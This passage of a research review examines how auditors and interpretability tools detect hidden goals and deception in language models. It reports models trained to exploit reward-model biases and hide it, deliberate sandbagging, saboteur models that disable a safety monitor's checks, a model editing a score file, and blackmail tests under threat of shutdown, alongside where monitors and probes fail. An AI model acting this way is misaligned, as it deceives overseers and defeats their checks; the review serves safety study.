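Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a language model can earn higher scores by exploiting them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

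The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training then rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The researchers left other biases out of this second stage, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, but the model still became more likely to write such verses. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just the habits it had practised.

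Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature that represented the biases. In ordinary text, it fired almost only on discussion of the fictional study or the biases the study described. But it also fired on all 100 short questions and statements that they formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant. Without the formatting, it fired on only one. Five more features that seemed related to the biases each fired on between 19% and 100% of the formatted prompts and on at most 3% of the unformatted ones. The model apparently treated the biases as part of its role as an assistant.

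These features also affected what the model wrote. After the model finished a one-line poem, suppressing them cut the probability that it would add a rhyme about the task from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model listed some law schools and then changed the subject. In 42% of samples it told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. Suppressing the features cut these rates to 6% and 0%.

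The bias features played a smaller part in the chocolate bias. When the model answered "Chocolate" to a question about the best ingredient to put in a soup, they contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and other recipe content, which didn't depend on the bias features, contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues think that training the model directly on chocolate had given it a fixed habit in addition to the general goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a stronger habit might have persisted. An auditor who found and removed the goal therefore couldn't assume that all the behaviour it had encouraged would stop.

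This explanation is coarse and leaves a lot out, but it connects several seemingly unrelated odd behaviours. It would be much harder to find without knowing the goal in advance. The researchers recognised the main feature partly because it fired on documents that described the biases in plain English, and the transcoder's training text included those documents.

### Can auditors find the goal without being told?

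Marks and colleagues tested this by asking four teams to investigate the model without telling them its goal. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the goal using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual ways of prompting the model. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

The result is good evidence that people can discover a hidden goal they haven't been told about. It is weaker evidence that internal tools help, because the unsuccessful team also lacked the training data. A team that could search the data might have found documents describing the biases the model had learned.

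The model also revealed some information in response to unusual prompts. In one method, it wrote the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret might have less effect. In another, it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and colleagues got information about the biases from 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. Those rates may be enough for an auditor, who can take as many samples as they like and needs only a few revealing ones.

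AI agents have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to finding the goal. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do less well on a new model.

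Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replicated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They made a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, and trained it to conceal its goal. This goal was harder to uncover than the original model's. An automated questioner could almost never get the new model to mention reward-model biases, even when the questioner had been given the secret or wrote the beginning of the model's replies. The two prompting tricks also failed.

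The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the original Llama. They added up how active each feature was at the start of the assistant's replies to their training prompts and looked at the 20 with the highest totals. One of these fired in conversations wherever the model acted on a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It also fired on the documents that described the biases. An auditor who noticed this pattern would have a strong clue that the behaviours had a common cause.

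However, in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so its usual label might have made it look irrelevant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for, and they didn't run a blind game with the new model. They are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the goal.

### Internal tools against questioning the model

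Testing tools on a single model can't show which work best in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

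The best tools worked by prompting the target model. One gave it raw text to continue, one had it write the user's messages, and one, called prefilling, supplied the opening words of its reply. A helper model generated many different prompts for each tool.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
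| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

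The comparison may be a little unfair to the internal tools. Apart from steering, they mostly showed the agent the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, while the helper model could generate prompts to follow up a particular suspicion. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations might leave little trace in that activity. Without the helper model, the three prompting tools were no better than ordinary chat, which suggests that much of their advantage came from trying many varied prompts.

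Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, where it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it could use prefilled replies with the helper model, without looking at any features.

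Even when a tool found the right evidence, the agent didn't always work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test results. The autoencoder showed highly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might have done better with the same evidence.

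*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with models that concealed a fact. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. Prefilling and having the model write the user's messages revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings, even when the researchers asked about it directly, but worked less well for the secret word. Tools that examine the model's internals usually worked better than reading its replies, but did less well than these prompting methods.

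When asked directly, the models could refuse without using the secret, so in many cases there was nothing for an internal tool to find. Other audits could have the same problem. An internal search needs a prompt that makes the model use the knowledge or goal in question, and choosing that prompt may be the hardest part if the auditor doesn't know what the knowledge or goal is.

### When the model won't explain itself

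Prompting can do well in these benchmarks because the models still reveal what they are hiding. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its planted bias and how often auditors found the bias without internal tools. Internal tools might therefore be more useful for models that don't reveal what they are hiding.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models, each of which had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no. Each input had ten fields describing something like a car or a request to an AI system, and the rule used one to four of them. A third of the models had learned to explain their rule correctly, a third had learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields, and the rest had not been trained to explain their answers. An auditing system saw ten inputs with a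 model's answers and had to predict how that model would answer other inputs.

The researchers also proved a limit on how much any internal tool could improve these predictions:

0 ≤ (best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's next answer beyond what the new input, the earlier answers and the model's explanation already reveal. If these already reveal everything, I is zero and the tool can't help. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can improve the auditor's predictions by at most 10 percentage points. So an internal tool can look impressive when the auditor it is compared with has no explanation from the model, even if it would add nothing once the auditor asked for one.

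When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best internal methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much the model's preference for yes over no would shift if a field changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

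Zhong and colleagues think this is because most of the tools mainly showed what was in the input. A feature for red, for example, might fire whenever the car is red, even if the model's rule ignores colour. The gradient methods came closer to showing which fields affected the decision. The test used a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and transcoders that others had already released for it. Those transcoders may not represent well what the researchers' extra training added. Still, it is discouraging that circuit tracing didn't help with rules that involved so few fields.

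Human investigators can also fail at blind audits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it could train the models.

### Planted goals and goals that arise naturally

In all these audits, researchers planted what the auditors were looking for. This gave the researchers a known answer to check against, but it may also have made the search easier. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small, interpretable part of its activity. A goal that develops gradually over long training might be spread more widely.

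Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier version of their study, when they trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The models' activity became biased towards the secret, and internal tools worked unrealistically well on the models that kept a secret word. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text, the advantage shrank. They expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be even harder to find.

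A natural goal could also be easier to find in one respect, because a model that developed it by accident wouldn't necessarily have been trained to hide it. Most of the models in *AuditBench* and the replication had been specially trained to resist the kinds of questions an auditor would ask. A capable model might still learn to conceal its goal without that training.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, and a human auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours by reading transcripts of tests that an automated agent had run. In one transcript, a model that had to fix a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's checks return nothing. In another, a model openly mentioned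 its hidden goal in its reasoning. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the others got lost among thousands of transcripts.

Nobody needed to look inside these models, and the study shows why an audit should start with the easiest methods. But Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the sabotaging models to conceal their sabotage, and they say that concealment, subtler sabotage or an ability to recognise tests could make auditing much harder.

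Developers also look inside the models they release, where nobody has deliberately planted a hidden goal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes internal representations related to a situation being fake or suspicious. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. However, suppressing a representation can disturb a model in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. Recognising a test is also different from having a hidden goal.

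Anthropic has also used its auditing agents on production models, starting with Claude Opus 4. It says that the agent with interpretability tools found some notable behaviours. But the example it highlights, a tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what it calls "spiritual bliss", came from an agent that only held many conversations with the model.

### Dishonest reasoning built from arithmetic

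The cosine case answers the argument from addition especially directly because the dishonest step was itself arithmetic. Like the "6 + 9" feature that the same model uses in addition, the feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8 supplies a stored result for a simple calculation. Although the mechanism for the arithmetic was messy, Lindsey and colleagues could usefully explain the dishonesty without knowing every rule the model uses for division. They only needed to find out which numbers went into the calculation, and one of them came from the hint.

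In the reward-bias model, researchers could also explain a goal that influenced many different replies. They described the goal with a handful of features, and suppressing those features reduced behaviours on quite different subjects. Although the goal was planted, this case is enough to refute the general claim that hidden goals must be at least as difficult to explain as addition. It provides little evidence about how often the same methods would work on goals that nobody planted.

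The benchmarks show that discovering an unknown behaviour is much harder than explaining one that researchers already suspect. But messy mechanisms don't seem to be the main obstacle. In *Pando*, the hidden rules were simple by design, and circuit tracing still didn't help. In *AuditBench*, the agent sometimes saw the right features but drew the wrong conclusion, or had no prompt that would bring out the behaviour. Better tools and more capable auditors could reduce these problems even if nobody finds a simpler account of how models add.

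## Can a coarse explanation be enough for safety?

The argument from addition assumes that making a model safe requires explaining the mechanisms behind its behaviour. A common reply is that safety requires an explanation at the right level, which may be far above individual neurons. To stop a model from misleading its users, it might be enough to know that the model represents a statement as false and that this representation affects what it writes next, without knowing how thousands of neurons produce the representation.

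This reply needs a standard for judging explanations, because otherwise people could defend any plausible story about a model by calling it high-level. Causal abstraction provides one, and some attractive accounts of how models add numbers don't meet it.

### Testing an explanation by swapping its variables

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the proposed explanation as two causal models, one with a huge number of variables and one with a few. They match each high-level variable to a group of low-level ones and ignore whatever is left over. The explanation is adequate if intervening on its variables predicts what the matching intervention does in the network:

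translate(network after an intervention) = explanation after the matching intervention

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the explanation has to predict the result. A researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces the part that supposedly carries one variable with its state on a source input. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the explanation and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which they agree:

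IIA = (swaps where the network and the explanation give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an explanation with an IIA of 100% is an exact abstraction of the network, and one with a lower score is an approximate one. Only swaps between different inputs test the mechanism. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only whether the explanation correctly predicts the network's ordinary outputs.

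Suppose someone explains addition with two variables, the range of ten in which the sum falls and its last digit. For 36 + 59, the variables are "in the nineties" and "ends in 5", which gives 95. To test the explanation, they replace only the last digit with the one from 41 + 27 = 68. The variables are now "in the nineties" and "ends in 8", so the explanation predicts 98. If the network also outputs 98 after the matching swap, the explanation passes this test.

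A slightly different explanation predicts a different answer after the swap. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a sum near 92, not for the nineties as such. If the model picks the number closest to 92 that has the right last digit, it still answers 95 to 36 + 59. But after the swap it should answer 88, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. One swap can therefore distinguish two explanations that checking the original answer can't.

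### Coarse accounts of addition that fail

An explanation can be approximately right without showing where it goes wrong. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model of addition that handles only multiples of ten. To add 36 and 59, it rounds them down to 30 and 50 and gets 80, but the true sum, 95, rounds down to 90. They calculate an average error of 4.5. The error on any particular sum is either 0, when the last digits add up to less than 10, or 10, when they don't, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. An auditor would learn much more from knowing when the explanation fails than from its average error.

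In a real network, a variable often doesn't correspond to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a set of directions, R, and swapping only the activity along them:

new state = base state + Rᵀ(R · source state − R · base state)

Training adjusts R until the swaps have the effects that the explanation predicts, so a fair test of the explanation needs pairs of inputs that weren't used in training.

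The explanation of addition taught in schools does badly on such tests. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for a carry variable in a Llama model and seemed to find one in the middle layers. But the carry correlated perfectly with the tens digit of the answer in the test examples, so the benchmark's creators think they probably found that digit instead. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of four-digit problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of a model and 12.5% in another. Success rates were also very low on the problems used for tuning, so the model may represent the carry in a form this method can't swap.

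In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found an explanation that works for part of the network. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then tested whether each layer held the three numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the total. The numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. In the layers between, it was partly accurate to say that the model had added two of the numbers, and most accurate to say that it had added the first two.

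Their solution was to let the explanation vary with the input, so that it includes a partial sum on the inputs where that works and no intermediate step on the others. This trades detail for faithfulness. An explanation with a single variable for the whole sum had perfect IIA at every layer, but it doesn't describe how the model adds. People can always make an explanation more faithful by making it less detailed, so a high score is impressive only if the explanation rules something out.

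Some coarse explanations are made of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) treats the difference between two numbers and the difference between their units as separate high-level variables, and reports that swapping them steers the model's choice. So a bag of heuristics can have a useful coarse explanation even if no textbook method describes it.

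### A direction for honesty

Representation engineering skips most of this work. Its proponents look for a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then read it or steer with it. In a typical procedure, a researcher collects the model's activity on many contrasting examples, such as the same statements under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and subtracts one average from the other:

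d = (average activity, honest examples) − (average activity, dishonest examples)

To read the property from a new state h, the researcher multiplies the matching entries of d and h and adds the products. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of d to h while the model runs.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, which average (3, 1) for honest examples and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. Then d is (2, −1), and the averages score 5 and 0. A new state of (1.5, 2) scores 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, which is below the midpoint of 2.5, so a simple probe would classify it as dishonest. Adding half of d moves the state to (2.5, 1.5), which scores 3.5. Steering has worked only if the model's statements also become more honest, but in *AuditBench* it often produced false confessions.

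In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this is the right level for understanding a complex system. They point out that a model's overall behaviour often changes little when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that we learn more from how components are organised than from studying them in isolation. They also say that representation engineering has already helped make models more honest and robust to attack, and helped them unlearn dangerous knowledge. They think developers can set a safety objective for the representations and check directly whether the model meets it.

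Their positive case is fairly convincing about where to start. A measurable target is useful, and researchers can notice that a direction separates honest answers from dishonest ones without a theory of every neuron. The argument from removing layers is weaker, because a model can lose a narrow ability when a layer is removed even if its overall behaviour stays the same. In the model that Feucht and colleagues studied, switching off 28 neurons was enough to ruin addition.

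Hendrycks and Hiscott object to mechanistic explanations because compression loses the unusual cases where risks arise. The same objection applies to their method. A direction for honesty compresses whatever happens when a model lies into a single number. This is much more compression than in a circuit with hundreds of nodes, so by their argument it should lose more of the unusual cases.

They could reply that a direction is a measuring instrument and need not explain everything, so researchers can test it on the unusual cases. This seems right, but the method's value then depends on those tests. The tests can at least be strict, because researchers can change any part of a network, which, as Geiger and colleagues point out, nobody can do with the weather.

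### How many lies do the probes catch?

Much of the later work on deception probes started from the method behind the linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in February 2025. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce that probe, which found that the written method and the released code set the threshold differently. The written method averages the probe's score over each response and sets the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of the calibration responses. The released code instead uses the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. The researchers attempting the reproduction could match the published performance only by using the code's threshold.

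The average score over a whole response usually varies less than the scores of single tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed generally won't be one that 1% of responses exceed. If one study measures false alarms per token and another per response, both may report a 1% rate for probes that differ considerably in how readily they flag text.

*Did you lie?* also tested, on twelve models, a probe built around the follow-up question in its title. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognized as honest. On a varied set of deceptive replies, the probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 for Qwen3-4B to 0.93 for Qwen3.5-27B. The probe didn't always do better on larger models. It scored 0.76 on Qwen3-32B, lower than on Qwen3-14B (0.80) or Qwen3.5-4B (0.82).

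Even with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, the probe could flag far more honest replies than lies, because most replies are honest. If it were equally accurate on honest replies and lies, it would wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. In a batch of 10,000 replies with 10 lies, it would catch about nine of the lies and raise about 700 false alarms.

Results at strict thresholds are more informative. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a dataset of 152,980 examples of falsehoods in nine models and used them to detect sabotage by AI agents. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the alternatives, which included a monitor based on Kimi K3, the agent's monitoring of its own work, and its self-report. The advantage was smaller on AUROC, where the probes beat the monitors for two of the three largest models. This is good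 evidence that, at the thresholds that matter in practice, internal activity adds to what a monitor can learn from text.

*Telling FIBS* also tested six models on political falsehoods, because models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive questions. The best type of probe scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a combination of linear probes. So a coarse explanation doesn't have to be a single direction, and requiring one may make detection somewhat less accurate.

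Detection gets harder when a probe has to cover several kinds of deception. *AgentDecept* tested a combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation. With false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 35.9% of the positive runs, compared with over half for the falsification probe alone, although its AUROC was 0.943. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so false alarms can add up over a long run. If a run had 30 turns, the false alarms were independent, and an auditor flagged the run whenever any turn crossed the threshold, about 45% of innocent runs would be flagged.

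One response is to build a probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) did this for 16 kinds, and 12 of the probes beat a general baseline on the kind they were built for. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the AUROC was at least 0.989. But only 8 of the 16 probes ranked among the top three on their own kind, so the kinds that people distinguish may not match the differences that probes use. The test data were also synthetic.

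The same study split each of its evaluation datasets in half and found the best of the 16 probes on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The choice was least stable where all the probes did badly, for instance when models doubled down on false claims about facts they knew. An auditor can therefore pick a reasonable probe only with examples of the kind of lie in question.

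A high score may also come from something other than lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on models that researchers had instructed to be honest or deceptive. If both instructions are equally common, the instruction matches the label "the model lied" at the rate

½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, a probe that detects only the instruction will classify replies as honest or deceptive with 90% accuracy. In a control test, the researchers inserted replies that made no claim, and probes could still tell the instructions apart. They recommend reporting how often the model lied in each condition. It is a separate question whether the labels used for these probes pick out a single phenomenon.

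Simple probes have nevertheless been hard to beat when researchers know what they want to detect. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This result supports training directly on labelled examples when the target is known. It is weaker evidence about how well each method finds unexpected behaviour, where sparse autoencoders had some success in the auditing studies.

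### The words a model is ready to say

A probe for deception measures one property that a researcher has chosen. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach and look for whatever concepts a model is ready to put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction at each layer to every token in the vocabulary. Moving the model's state along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 varied prompts. In simplified form,

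J = average of (change in the final state / change in the state at this layer)

token scores = W · J · (current state)

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts that the model could talk about if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to mention them.

The tokens with the highest scores give a short list of concepts. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this made the answer implied by the new concept the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet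 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These success rates are much like an interchange-intervention accuracy for an explanation with one intermediate variable.

They also checked whether the readable part of the activity does more than the rest. For 90 such questions, they built a direction for each intermediate concept from averages, much as in representation engineering, and split it into two parts. The part the lens could read made up about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the other part did so in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when they held the readable part fixed. On these questions, most of what the averages picked up had little effect on the model's answer.

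The researchers claim more broadly that deliberate reasoning passes through this readable space while automatic computation bypasses it. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped that language for another in the readable space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could tell that a French sentence in the middle didn't belong.

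A second test used the number of characters in a line of text. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readable space, and a swap meant to change a count in the forties to one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count spelled out, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

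Suppressing the ten most active readable directions at every position had similar effects. In the strongest version, the model could answer almost none of the questions that required an unspoken step, but it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activity.

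This is strong evidence that the distinction holds for the tasks tested. It's weaker evidence for a general law, because the language test used only eight passages and the line test eleven, and the researchers can't predict whether a new task will use the readable space. They suggest that independence from this space could serve as a definition of "automatic" for language models. Automatic computation would then bypass the space by definition, which would be true but uninformative. The empirical finding is that the division between tasks that use the space and tasks that don't roughly matches the human distinction.

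Like a probe, the readout can pick up information that the model isn't using. "Spanish" appeared in the readable space about as often when the model was continuing the passage, even though swapping it then made no difference.

Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers when given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which gives a high-level account of several steps. But in another experiment, swaps worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the readable space or represents them in directions that the lens doesn't match. If addition were automatic and deception deliberate, we could infer little about deception from the messy circuits for addition, but neither premise has been established.

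Some of the examples involve deception. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the readout. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained to secretly please reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. These cases show that the lens can reveal something the text doesn't, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for deception in general.

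The researchers also used the lens to test whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises evaluations, a question its system card had left open. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed readable directions such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

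### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned the argument for coarse tools into a research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The researchers check their progress on a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that resembles the safety problem. They start with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated only if those fail.

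The pragmatic programme doesn't require explaining a whole model. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, summarises the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. On a simple reading, this means an 81% chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment, which fits Nanda's view of interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

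The ambitious programme aims to understand how networks work, including the parts that no current safety task requires us to understand. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes it as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can predict. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the pragmatic proposal defends this kind of bet by citing Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. But supporters of many unsuccessful research programmes could have made the same defence, so it doesn't show how much of a limited budget the bet deserves.

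The pragmatic programme has the better record at detecting known problems, where simple probes and prompting have done well. Its weak point is the proxy task. A team that judged a deception probe by its AUROC alone could pick one that mostly detects the instruction the model received, and wouldn't see the mistake in the score. Finding it takes controls and interventions like those people developed while trying to understand mechanisms. The programmes also overlap. Nanda's team recommends setting aside limited time for curiosity-driven work and then validating it on a proxy task, and Gurnee and colleagues used a general theory about how models reason to build a tool that auditors can apply with few resources.

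### What each use requires

A coarse explanation is most clearly enough for ranking outputs by how suspicious they are. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 runs involve deception, and that a probe catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. It would flag about 125 runs, of which 25 would be deceptive. A reviewer would find deception in one of every five flagged runs, compared with one in 200 if they picked at random. Reviewers don't much need to know how the model produces the activity that the probe measures, as long as the probe keeps working on the runs being ranked.

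Predicting behaviour in a new setting requires more. A probe may fail there if it tracks an instruction, topic or writing style that happened to accompany lies in its training data. A causal account is more likely to hold, because researchers have shown that changing the variable it identifies changes the behaviour. It also helps to know which inputs the account fails on, as Pîslar and colleagues tried to find out for sums. No published deception probe comes with a causal account that researchers have tested across many settings. For now, predicting when a model will deceive depends mostly on testing it in situations that resemble the new one.

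None of these methods can certify that a model never deceives. In the illustrative batch above, a run has a 0.5% chance of being deceptive before the check. A flag from the probe raises that chance forty-fold, but the absence of a flag only lowers it to 0.25%. More testing reduces the remaining uncertainty slowly. Even if the 180 blackmail runs had been independent samples from a single situation, finding no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

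Better coarse tools would improve these numbers, but they would still miss parts of the computation. The Jacobian lens reads concepts that have a one-token name and doesn't show how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might repeat a harmful behaviour during training until it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the space that the lens reads, so they don't claim that monitoring this space is sufficient. To rule out such a behaviour, an auditor would need to know about the parts of the computation that the coarse explanation omits.

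## Does deception correspond to anything definite inside a network?

Even a coarse deception detector needs something measurable in the network that reliably accompanies deception. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that nobody has shown what that would be. Calling a system deceptive is an intentional description, which explains what the system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it, as in "the model wants the inspector to think the records are safe." Interpretability research mostly produces algorithmic descriptions, which explain how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, as in "these attention heads copy the operands to the last position." You could know thousands of true statements about attention heads without knowing whether the statement about the inspector is true. The post therefore predicts that many more interpretability results would still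 not give us a reliable deception detector.

This argument doesn't depend on whether models really have minds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, by which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. Programmers attribute beliefs in this way when they conclude that a model "thinks" their project uses a different tool, and correct it. On this view, a model could have a belief, or an intention to deceive, without any part of it representing either.

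### From one variable to the whole network

In the easiest case, a single internal variable matches the mental state. Refusal seems to work this way in some models, where one direction in the model's activity reliably triggers a refusal. A researcher can then replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction.

Deception might instead break down into simpler states. To mislead an inspector, a model might represent what is true, predict what the inspector will conclude from each possible reply, and favour the reply that leads to the wrong conclusion. Each of these could have its own variable even if deception as a whole has none. A model might also represent the same thing in several ways. For example, it might store three slightly different versions of a fact and use a different one depending on the question's wording. A detector that reads only one version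 would then miss the others.

A detector would be hardest to build if the state belonged to the computation as a whole. A chess program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for the piece behind it, and its opponents may learn to expect them. But the program needn't contain anything that stands for discovered attacks, because each one can come out of the search separately. Smith and colleagues use this example to show that behaviour can follow a pattern without a common internal cause, though they don't think language models work exactly like this.

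Looking for the part of a network that contains its deception may be the same mistake made by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's imagined visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. One commenter on *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* objected that the network must still implement the deceptive state somehow, and that tracing it to one half of the network would be better than pointing to the whole. That seems right, but knowing which half wouldn't help an auditor much, because a detector needs something that differs between honest and deceptive runs, and both halves are active in either kind of run.

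### Looking for the ingredients

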